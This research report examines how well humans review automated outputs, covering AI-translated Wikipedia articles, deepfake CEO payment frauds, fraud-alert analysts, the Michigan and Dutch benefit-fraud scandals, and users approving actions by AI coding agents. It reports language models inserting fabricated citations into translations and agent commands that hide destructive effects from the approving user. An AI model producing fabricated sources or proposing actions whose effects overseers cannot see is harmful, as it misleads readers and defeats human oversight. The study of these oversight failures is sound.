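Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, and for two decades it had its own edition of Wikipedia. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), written by a member of the committee that decides which language editions to keep, gives the reasons for closing it. Only one or two Greenlandic users had ever contributed, so outsiders must have posted most of the content. Some of it came from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and, later, from tools such as Google Translate. The result was often nonsense, and most articles were short or unintelligible.

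The site's only active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, noticed the problem and had to find and delete the machine-made text. The administrator had the language skill that the contributors lacked, but worked alone and saw the articles only after publication. A competent reader needs minutes to judge a page of false Greenlandic that takes a few seconds to produce.

On 12 September 2025, the committee accepted a proposal to close the edition and move what remained to the Incubator, a site for trial versions of new editions. It cited the risk of harm to the language, the lack of real users and an apparently negative attitude to the project in Greenland. Closure prevents further damage but also removes a place where Greenlandic speakers could have written their own articles, though that loss was probably small because so few of them were taking part.

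More time or care would not have helped the outsiders. Having a program translate the text back into English would have been a weak check. A 2021 study by Zouhar and colleagues, cited by Sarti and colleagues, found that back-translation made users more confident in a machine translation without improving it. A program may also turn garbled Greenlandic into sensible English by filling in the probable meaning.

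A Welsh project avoids part of the problem by generating less text. The National Library of Wales' *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* describes a plan to create 1,000 biographies for the Welsh Wikipedia with AI, under human oversight. Each article's fact box and images come directly from Wikidata, a multilingual database, so nobody has to translate them or check the translation.

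### Paid translators on Wikipedia

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles. Its founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, describes the process in *Ten thousand translated articles* (Zimmermann, 2026). A translator picks an article, has a language model draft the translation, checks the facts and citations, and publishes the result under their own account. More experienced translators look at samples of the work, but no second person has to approve an article. In three years, 80 translators published 10,000 articles this way.

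In March 2026, 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* reported that Wikipedia editors had found serious errors in AI-translated articles. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family of French nobles cited a page of a book for the family's origins, but Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, checked the page and found that it didn't mention the family. Other articles had swapped sources or new, unsourced sentences. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had new paragraphs that cited unrelated material.

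Even a reader fluent in both languages can miss a fabricated citation when the sentence makes sense, the book exists and the page number looks precise. To catch the error, the translator has to compare the draft with the original article or check the cited book.

Zimmermann accepts that there were fabricated citations and that some translators "clearly hadn't read their own output". He argues that such cases were rare, since people had flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 articles for such problems. But people can only flag problems in articles they have checked. If editors had looked closely at only a tenth of the articles, the same number of flags would imply an error rate ten times as high. Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list, to avoid choosing bad examples, and quickly found several errors. That sample is too small to give a rate either, but it suggests that the flags understate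 the problem. Checking 200 articles chosen at random would give a much better estimate.

OKA studied its own work in late 2025, using 119 articles and 1,068 hours of translation. Translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publication. About three-quarters of their corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning. The study shows that many translators did real work, and Zimmermann concludes that nobody should publish the drafts unreviewed. But the study counted only their corrections, so it can't show how much they missed.

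### Lack of time and lack of skill

In a Wikipedia discussion quoted by 404 Media, one commenter complained that many of the translators had very poor English and "don't read through their work (or are incapable of seeing problems)". More time or a better reason to care might help translators who don't read their drafts, but not those who can't see the problems.

OKA pays by the hour, with no bonus for volume, which removes the incentive to skim that comes with pay per word. But a job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week. At 40 hours a week, that is about $2.30 an hour and two to eight hours per article. The articles in OKA's own study took nine hours on average. The advertisement dates from when OKA had published only about 1,500 articles, and short articles take less time. Still, a translator who aimed for 20 a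 week could hardly have checked every citation.

Zimmermann told 404 Media that there is no fixed quota, and that some of the worst cases came from individual enthusiasm rather than pressure. These translators had produced unusually large amounts for the hours they reported, which he now regards as a warning sign. If he is right, hourly pay gave them time to check their work, and they didn't use it. OKA can easily watch for this pattern, but that check won't catch a slow, diligent translator with weak English.

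OKA has since told translators to leave out any sentence whose sources they have not checked themselves. It also now asks them to run each finished draft through a second language model, which compares it with the original and lists possible discrepancies. This could help a hurried translator, as highlights helped the professionals in *QE4PE*. It would help someone with poor English less, because they have to decide whether each discrepancy is real. Zimmermann agrees that AI can't be trusted to check AI on its own and describes the step as an addition to human review. OKA is also considering having translators review each other's articles before publication, which would help compensate for weak language skills if the second translator knows the languages better than the first.

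Wikipedia's LLM-assisted translation guideline allows editors to add a language model's translation to an English article only after someone skilled in both languages has reviewed it and checked the sources. Editors may keep an unreviewed draft outside the encyclopedia proper if they label it. But translators judge their own skill, and people who know a language poorly may not realise how much they are missing.

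Wikipedia's editors also adopted a rule for OKA translators that applies whatever caused the errors. A translator who receives four justified warnings within six months about content that fails verification will be blocked if another example turns up. Editors may then delete that person's work unless someone in good standing takes responsibility for it. Zimmermann would prefer a rule that covered everyone, but says this one largely matches OKA's existing policy. The rule should stop the least reliable translators, but only after volunteers have caught them five times, which requires someone to open the source each time.

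## Staff who approve payments and clear fraud alerts

Fraudsters use AI to imitate executives, and the employee who makes the payment may be the last person who can stop the fraud. That employee relays an output that the fraudster designed to deceive. A fraud analyst instead reviews orders or payments that a shop's or bank's own model has flagged as risky, most of which may be legitimate.

The known cases can't show how often employees catch fake instructions, because companies have little reason to publicise attempts their staff stopped. Fraud analysts' performance is easier to measure. In the more realistic of two experiments, professional analysts who saw a model's risk score stopped 49% of the fraudulent orders and refused 12% of the legitimate ones.

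### Fifteen transfers at Arup

In mid-January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer (CFO) in the UK. The message said the company had to carry out a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. The employee had doubts but joined a video call, and China Daily (2024) reports that his doubts faded once he saw what looked like the CFO and several colleagues.

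Everyone else on the video call was a deepfake, an AI-generated image and voice made to pass as a real person. The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* reports that the "CFO" spent most of the call giving instructions about transfers and ended it in a hurry. The Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a reply to a legislator, adds that the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance, did not interact with the employee during it, and sent further instructions by instant message.

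He made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million to five local bank accounts. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, puts the loss at $25.6 million and says the employee discovered the fraud when he checked with head office, about a week after the first contact. If the transfers were of similar size, checking after the first one would have saved more than 90% of the money.

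The employee was right to suspect the message, but he made the mistake of relying on the video call to check it, when the fraudsters had set up the call too. Watching for longer would probably not have helped him. In May 2024, an employee of another multinational company in Hong Kong spent nearly 30 minutes on a video call with a fake boss and then transferred almost HK$4 million.

### One question at Ferrari

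The same year, a Ferrari executive took a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The caller had Vigna's southern Italian accent and urged him to help with an urgent, confidential transaction, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*. The executive noticed that the intonation was slightly mechanical. Fortune (2024) reports that he apologised, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up.

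The executive became suspicious because he listened carefully, but the question exposed the caller. He might not have asked it if the imitation had been better. A company can avoid relying on suspicion by requiring such a question, or an agreed code word, for every unusual request.

The question worked because the answer was recent and private. Vigna's job history would have been a poor test, since anyone can look it up. Even the question about the book might have failed if the fraudster had been reading Vigna's email. At Arup, almost any question might have been enough, because a recording can't answer, though the fraudsters could still have blamed a bad connection and carried on by message.

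### How well people recognise deepfakes

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found that people did not do significantly better than chance. Its preprint, *As good as chance*, gives an average accuracy of 55.5% across 86,155 participants, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 57% for video and 62% for audio, but the margins of error for both include 50%. On a separate measure, people had a 39% chance of detecting a fake. Training, AI support and similar aids raised average accuracy to 65%.

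Newer tests have had very different results, partly because they use different fakes. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people recognised 282 of 390 deepfake videos (72%) and called 82 of 390 real ones fake (21%). They were equally confident about real and fake videos. Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) found that people were better than software at spotting fake videos, but no better than chance at spotting fake photos.

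Voices seem to be harder. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that people took a cloned voice for the real person about 80% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard short openings of scam calls, half read by AI and half by humans. They were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and were often moderately or highly confident. The clips used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so the result may partly reflect how those two people read a script. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people did better than chance with both faces and voices.

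These tests asked people whether each clip was fake, whereas an employee on a work call is thinking about the payment. But an employee may know the boss's habits and notice when something seems wrong, as the Ferrari executive did. Even if employees matched the 72% in the video test, they would let through more than a quarter of the fakes.

They would also raise far too many false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 video calls about payments is fake. An employee who wrongly suspected 21% of genuine callers would challenge about 210 real colleagues for every fake call. Most people would soon stop challenging anyone. Wilson (2026), in *1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents*, describes a US survey that found low confidence in employees' ability to identify AI scams, and that low confidence seems realistic.

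### Why calling back works better than watching

To call back, the employee ends the conversation and phones the supposed sender, such as the CFO, on a number from the company's own directory. A better deepfake is harder to recognise on screen, but the call still goes to the real CFO's phone, which the fraudster would also have to take over.

Calling back also causes few false alarms, because a real CFO will confirm a real request. Calling back therefore raises the catch rate c while keeping the false correction rate f close to zero, whereas an employee who just becomes more suspicious of what is on the screen raises both rates.

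The call has to be compulsory. If employees call back only when a request seems wrong, and 40% of fakes do, they will catch at most 40%. If a rule gets them to call in 95% of cases, they can catch nearly 95%, however convincing the fakes are. The rule can be limited to calls before the first payment to any new account. At Arup, that would have meant at most five calls, and the first should have exposed the fraud.

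ThePrint lists calling pre-verified numbers as a recommended practice. Hong Kong police give similar advice and also suggest asking the person on screen to turn their head, which can make a face swap visibly fail. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested this with detection software in 108 live sessions, using two face-swapping programs. Random movements improved detection overall. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of real from fake, the software scored 0.88 when people sat still and 0.99 when the researchers averaged its results over several movements.

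But some movements were of little use. When people covered part of their face, the score against one of the programs fell only from 0.91 to 0.84, possibly because the program had a setting designed to handle hands and other objects. The complete system missed 2 of the 72 fake sessions and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine ones. Only six people took part, and the study didn't test whether a human viewer would notice the same flaws. It's worth asking for a head turn, but a normal-looking result shouldn't replace the phone call.

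### When the person who confirms is fake or mistaken

*Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that US prosecutors charged three people in November 2026 over an alleged fraud that exploited victims' habit of checking with someone else. The group allegedly imitated chief executives and usually approached accounts staff. They allegedly told employees to contact lawyers at large international firms who were supposedly working on the deal, then impersonated the lawyers too. One defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script, titled "Lawyer Call", for persuading victims not to talk to colleagues.

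An employee who spoke to such a lawyer could reasonably have felt that a second professional had confirmed the request. To confirm it properly, the employee would have had to find the law firm's number independently. The demand for secrecy is easier to recognise than a synthetic voice. Fraudsters also demanded secrecy at Arup and Ferrari, so a company could tell its staff that no genuine instruction will ever forbid them to verify it.

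Fraudsters deceived the chairman of Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo group. Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) reports that he believed a request was genuine and told the finance department to arrange a series of transfers to foreign accounts. He thought he was talking to a lawyer, according to Fadilpašić's *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (2026). TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message* puts the amount at €95 million.

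If the finance staff had phoned the chairman, he would have confirmed the order because he had really given it. A call-back proves only that the person who answers gave the instruction. The chairman was also relaying instructions, so somebody needed to call the lawyer he believed he had been talking to.

Two-person approval, in which a second employee must authorise a payment, has a similar weakness. Suppose each employee misses 40% of fakes. If they judge independently, both will miss only 16%, but if the second approves whatever the first approved, the pair will still miss 40%. Two people who sat through the same fake meeting are also likely to make the same mistake. The second approver should therefore stay out of the original conversation, make the call personally, and have the authority to hold up a payment the chairman wants.

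### How a fraud alert reaches an analyst

A shop that takes thousands of orders a day can't phone every customer, so it uses a model to choose which orders people review. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system at a large online retailer. The model gives each order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves orders that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the remaining 15% or so, plus some others that the retailer's own rules flag.

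For each order, the analyst sees the addresses, the items, details of the customer's device and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the order, refuse it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer to confirm the purchase. Escalation is much more reliable than a decision based on the screen, but the researchers assume it takes ten minutes.

About 15% of the orders between the two thresholds were fraudulent, so an analyst who opens an alert will usually find a legitimate order. Fraud is much more common here than cancer is in breast screening, but the analyst still learns to expect legitimate orders. If the shop lowers the bottom threshold to be safe, the extra alerts will mostly be false alarms, and the analyst will have less time for each one.

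More alerts can even lead analysts to stop less fraud. Suppose they review 1,400 alerts a day, of which 15% are fraudulent, and stop 49% of the frauds, or about 103. The shop then doubles the number of alerts without hiring anyone, and only 2% of the new alerts are fraudulent. If the rush and the longer runs of good orders reduce the catch rate to 40%, the analysts will stop about 95.

### What scores and explanations did for analysts

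Two experiments with the same three professional analysts tested what information the screen should show. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave them real orders from the retailer, first with only the order data, then with the model's score added, and finally with both the score and an explanation of it. The explanation listed the six factors that most affected the score, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green. The researchers tried three common methods of generating these lists.

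Half of the orders in that experiment were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated it with more orders and the real fraud rate of 15%, and they let the analysts escalate.

| Information on the screen | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Average time | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s |
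| Data, score and explanation | 56.5% to 59.7% | 43.0 to 50.3 s | 80.9% to 83.2% | 57.7 to 67.3 s |

The score saved time in both experiments, but accuracy fell in one and rose in the other. The fall, in Jesus and colleagues' experiment, may be due to the artificially high share of fraud. Their analysts classified 77% of the orders as legitimate when they could see the score, which would be sensible in their normal job but guarantees many misses when half the orders are fraudulent. The fall was also only borderline significant, with 200 orders at each of the two stages compared. The later experiment, in which accuracy rose, is a better guide to ordinary work.

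Much of the time saved in the later experiment came from fewer escalations. The experiment's average times appear to include the ten minutes for each escalated order. Analysts escalated 5.9% of orders without the score and 2.2% with it, and that difference alone would account for 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order. Without the escalation time, the average would have fallen only from about 44 seconds to 38.

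Analysts took longer with the explanations than with the score alone, and they were not significantly more accurate. They stopped 38% to 41% of the fraud with an explanation and 49% with only the score, although that difference could be chance. They still felt more confident with explanations, and with one of the three methods they said they were sure of 36% of their decisions, up from 24% with the score alone.

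The researchers also tried explanations built from irrelevant details, such as the seconds in an order's timestamp. Analysts recognised these as poor, but their accuracy was still 81.2%. They had probably learned to ignore the explanations, which told them little they couldn't see in the order data. Because the analysts went through the stages in a fixed order, practice or fatigue could have affected all these comparisons.

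### When approving everything would be more accurate

Fraud made up 15% of the orders, so an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, slightly more often than the professionals who had the score. But that analyst would stop no fraud. The score improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing the share of good orders that analysts refused, from 18.7% to 12.0%. The share of fraud they stopped hardly changed, from 48.6% without the score to 49.3% with it.

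Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured the cost of the mistakes. They count a missed fraud as costing three times the value of the order, and a wrongly refused order as costing 0.8 times its value, since some customers will pay another way or come back later. Applied to 1,000 reviewed orders of $100 each, those weights give:

| | Approve everything | Analysts with the score |
|---|---|---|
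| Frauds missed | 150 | 76 |
| Good orders refused | 0 | 102 |
| Total mistakes | 150 | 178 |
| Cost of mistakes | $45,000 | about $31,000 |

The analysts make more mistakes but save the retailer about $14,000, before subtracting their wages. The weights suit a shop better than a benefits office, where a false accusation of fraud can leave someone without an income.

The same figures suggest that the analysts escalated too little once they had the score. About 9% of the orders they approved were fraudulent. Investigating 100 of these orders at random would take a senior analyst about 17 hours and prevent roughly 9 frauds, worth $2,700 at the researchers' weights. That is about $160 an hour, probably more than the analyst costs, though some honest customers would resent the call.

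## Officials who pass on automated accusations of benefit fraud

If a benefits office wrongly finds someone guilty of fraud, that person may have to repay several times what they received, and the office can take the money from their wages.

Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to make tens of thousands of fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015. The state later reversed 85% of the findings made by the computer alone and 44% of those an investigator had also handled. The two groups of cases differed from the start, so the gap between these figures does not measure the benefit of human review. Neither figure shows what share of false accusations the investigators caught. MiDAS followed fixed if-then rules and did not learn from data, but the agency's staff had much the same job as people who review AI.

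### How MiDAS found fraud

MiDAS compared the earnings claimants reported with those their employers reported. Northern Express describes a part-time worker, paid every two weeks, who halved each payment to report a weekly figure. Her employer had reported her actual pay for each week, so the numbers didn't match, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

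Other mismatches came from the system's own arithmetic, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. If an employer reported only a quarterly total, MiDAS divided it equally among the 13 weeks. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses his job and claims benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would record $500 in wages for each week, and he would appear to have hidden eight weeks of wages.

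MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information, and why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with a list of possible answers. If a claimant ticked "I needed the money", the system's rules led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if they had just denied lying.

Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post, and not replying also counted as fraud. Many may never have seen the questions. MiDAS searched up to six years back, so it wrote to people who had stopped claiming long ago and might have moved. Its emails asked people to check their online account but didn't mention fraud.

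The penalty was four times the overpayment, or double for a first offence under $500, plus interest of 1% a month. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a demand for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. If a claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, the agency could start collecting from tax refunds and wages. In 2014 it recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases, over five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015).

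### What the staff did

Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an appeal ruling, states that no human took part in the fraud findings. At that stage the court was taking the claimants' allegations as true, and the claimants later dropped this one. Staff could carry out every step except generating the questionnaire. They opened cases when employers objected, typed in answers that arrived by post and sometimes made the fraud finding themselves, though with the same if-then rules as the computer.

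The records often make it hard to tell who decided a case. In December 2014, an employee entered one man's handwritten answers from 2012 and opened fraud cases against him. MiDAS closed the cases in an automatic batch about four hours later, but another employee swore that she had decided them. The agency eventually reversed the findings.

In another case, an examiner swore that he had made the decision against the claimant, Michelle Davison, and that his manager had approved it. The agency had posted the questionnaire to an address where she probably no longer lived. A later letter to that address came back undelivered, and Davison then gave the agency the address of a homeless shelter, but the agency did not send the questionnaire again. Seventeen days after she updated her address, it ruled that she had committed fraud. She won her appeal in 2017. The manager's approval added little because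 neither the manager nor the examiner had heard from Davison.

A contractor had recommended automation partly because staff considered fraud findings too punitive and were reluctant to make them. That reluctance may have let some fraud through, but it also protected innocent claimants.

Some officials did object. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. In August 2015, when MiDAS had been running for nearly two years, the agency's director switched off its automatic fraud decisions after staff told her that it was finding fraud too often. So the staff had noticed a pattern that they could not correct case by case.

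### Why 85% and 44% are not catch rates

The figures come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The state re-examined every unappealed fraud penalty from the period.

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed | Number reversed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
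| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

News reports often give the computer's error rate as 93%, a figure from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had checked 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). The line between the two groups is also uncertain. The table puts 64% in the automatic group, but in a related lawsuit the agency estimated that only 14.8% of its findings were potentially automatic, presumably using a narrower definition.

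In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to deceive anyone, so the accusation of fraud was wrong even though they could still owe the overpayment.

Nobody assigned the cases to the computer or to an investigator at random. In a sample the US Department of Labor examined, most findings of intentional fraud were automatic ones against people who had not returned the questionnaire. The state's reviewers overturned every finding based only on a failure to respond, so the 85% partly reflects a decision about what counts as evidence. The cases with staff involvement had also included contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), so those accusations may have been stronger before an investigator did anything.

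The figures also leave out any accusations that investigators dropped. Even if investigators never dropped a true accusation, the 44% is compatible with very different catch rates:

| | Investigators received accusations as bad as the computer's | Investigators received better accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Share wrong before review | 85% | 44% |
| Accusations dropped | about 62,000 | none |
| Catch rate | 86% | 0% |
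| Share wrong among those confirmed | 44% | 44% |

Both extremes are implausible, because the first would mean investigators dropped about as many accusations as the entire review covered, and the second would mean they never dropped any. The real catch rate was probably somewhere in between, but the published totals aren't enough to estimate it more precisely.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that reviewers reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. Another 15% followed new information from the claimant, and in 7.5% the agency had received the relevant information only after its decision.

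Nearly three-quarters of these errors therefore came from a faulty method that the investigators shared with the computer. An investigator who spent another hour on the file would have reached the same answer. Weekly figures from the employer would have settled the matter, but the agency found that employers were often reluctant to provide them. Some claimants in this group may have worked while claiming, because reviewers reversed the finding whenever the weekly figures were missing. Without the reversals over averaged wages, the reversal rate would have been about 13%.

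### Compensation in Michigan

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency seized his tax refund the following June, before the appeal was resolved. That September it accepted that he had been eligible all along and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven Michigan Supreme Court justices held that people could sue the state for damages over such violations of their rights.

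Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people share the money (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), an average of less than $7,000 each. The agency put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, but the settlement covers only those who had to pay, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to defend themselves (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023). Separately, the state's own review led to refunds of more than $20.8 million.

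In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court ruled that two supervisors were immune because they had not broken any clearly established law. The court noted that the four remaining claimants had received notices and could have appealed before the agency collected anything. Claims against two contractors were still pending then.

Michigan now requires staff to review every accusation of unemployment fraud. In 2021 a lawyer told Bridge Michigan that he was still getting daily calls about problems like the earlier ones. His callers are not a representative sample, but required review would not stop such errors if staff still lacked the facts or followed a bad rule.

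### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay childcare benefits. A student with three children under six received a bill for over €100,000 that took nine years to clear up, according to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database.

The tax authority's model was a self-learning system that scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). It did not decide that anyone had committed fraud. An official checked the applications with high scores, but could not see why the model had scored them that way. One of the inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which gave foreign nationals higher scores (DutchNews.nl, 2021).

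An official who found a small mistake could leave a family with a large debt. For years, the tax authority reclaimed the entire benefit if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. This rule applied however the family had been selected for review. A family that received €10,000 and could not document €300 of its own contribution would have owed the full €10,000, while a proportionate rule might have required it to repay only a few hundred euros.

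Judges were supposed to be a further check, but the country's highest administrative court upheld rulings against the parents and was later severely criticised for it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that a parliamentary inquiry blamed the government's policies and also criticised members of parliament and the press for creating hype.

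The rules mostly explain why the harm was so large, while the model helped determine who suffered it. Inspectors also discriminated without the model. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reports that they had used people's second nationality when deciding whom to investigate. Switching off the model would have left both that practice and the all-or-nothing repayments in place.

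Rotterdam used a different model to select welfare recipients for investigation. Lighthouse Reports found that small errors by people the model flagged had led to benefit cuts, large repayments and sometimes the loss of all benefits. There too, mild penalties for small errors would have made a wrong or unfair flag much less damaging.

### Experiments on selective use of advice

An official might follow a risk score because a computer produced it, or because it matches the official's own prejudice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test both possibilities.

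In the first experiment, 605 people saw a prediction about teachers' performance alongside other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. People followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, the source of the advice made no significant difference.

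The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They showed no extra trust in the algorithm either, but the stereotype made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that the childcare scandal, which had become public shortly before, had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This may be right, although people can also be more careful in a survey about discrimination than when handling a full caseload.

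Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias, but they tested only whether people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert, which is narrower than the term's usual meaning. Their comparison would have shown no difference even if everyone had followed wrong advice from both. The doctors who read chest X-rays did something similar, accepting wrong advice about equally often whichever label it carried. The experiments are therefore compatible with the scandals. The participants also had evidence that contradicted the advice, whereas Michigan's staff often had only an unanswered questionnaire and a rule that treated the failure to answer as guilt.

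In *‘Just like I thought’*, researchers showed Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers used this advice selectively, trusting and following the recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explanations did not change how much they trusted the system.

The average catch rate can look acceptable even when officials stop wrong accusations selectively. Suppose an official stops 70% of wrong accusations against one group and 30% against another. If the groups have equal numbers of wrong accusations, the overall catch rate is 50%, but a wrong accusation against someone in the second group is more than twice as likely to go through. A benefits office would need to measure each group separately to notice the difference.

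### Caseworkers who overrule the computer

Caseworkers can catch wrong risk scores when they have other information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff at an American child protection hotline who saw a computer-generated risk score before deciding whether to investigate a family. Some of the scores were wrong because of a technical fault, and staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. Staff had the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they could notice when a score didn't fit what they knew.

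In a later trial, *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised whether child protection workers got real-time support from an algorithm when choosing which reports to investigate (N = 4,681). Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21% with the algorithm. Workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk but did not follow the predictions mechanically, and the researchers estimate that workers using the algorithm would do better than the algorithm alone. The trial gives no catch rate and did not involve decisions about fraud, but it is good evidence that officials can add something to an algorithm when they have discretion and facts of their own.

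There is less evidence about reviewers in welfare systems already in use. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) compares six of these systems, including MiDAS, and judges whether human oversight is real partly by how often reviewers reject the algorithm's recommendations. In Michigan, this override rate would have helped identify investigators who passed on false accusations. If 85% of the accusations reaching an investigator were wrong, rejecting fewer than 85% meant passing on some false ones.

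*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that flags possible mistakes in American food benefits for staff to check. It assumes that 80% of flags point to real errors, that each flag takes five minutes to check, and that staff correct 80% of the real errors they review. If so, checking 100 flags would take just over eight hours and lead to 64 corrections. Few of the reviewers measured in medicine, translation or payment fraud caught as much as 80%. If caseworkers corrected only half of the real errors, the same eight hours would lead to 40 corrections, and each would take about 60% more staff time.

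## Users who approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or an email account, so that it can act as well as write. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, takes it, observes the outcome and repeats. The software around the model can pause this loop before an action and wait for the user's approval.

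The best data on these approvals come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. When researchers planted one clearly dangerous command among the requests, people stopped it 13.6% of the time and an automated check did so 89% of the time. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with that check, so it had an interest in the result.

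### What the user sees

Until August 2026, Claude Code could read files freely by default but needed approval to edit a file or run a command, as *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes. The approval request shows the proposed action, and the user can allow it, refuse it, or allow it and opt out of similar requests.

Other agents ask for approval more often or not at all. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT needed separate approval for every action its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, the researchers could not set any permissions, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking for approval.

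Even a user who reads every word of an approval request may not learn what the command will do. In one test task from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user tells the agent to publish a project by running a program called "tool", and the agent proposes exactly that command. The program also replaces the project's source code with a comment, which the command doesn't show. In another task, an ordinary database update also deletes three tables. To find either problem, the user would have to inspect the program itself, and the program that overwrites the source code isn't in readable form.

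### Twelve seconds per request

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that users face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, or four hours a day over a five-day week. If a user gets 200 requests in those four hours, one arrives every 72 seconds on average.

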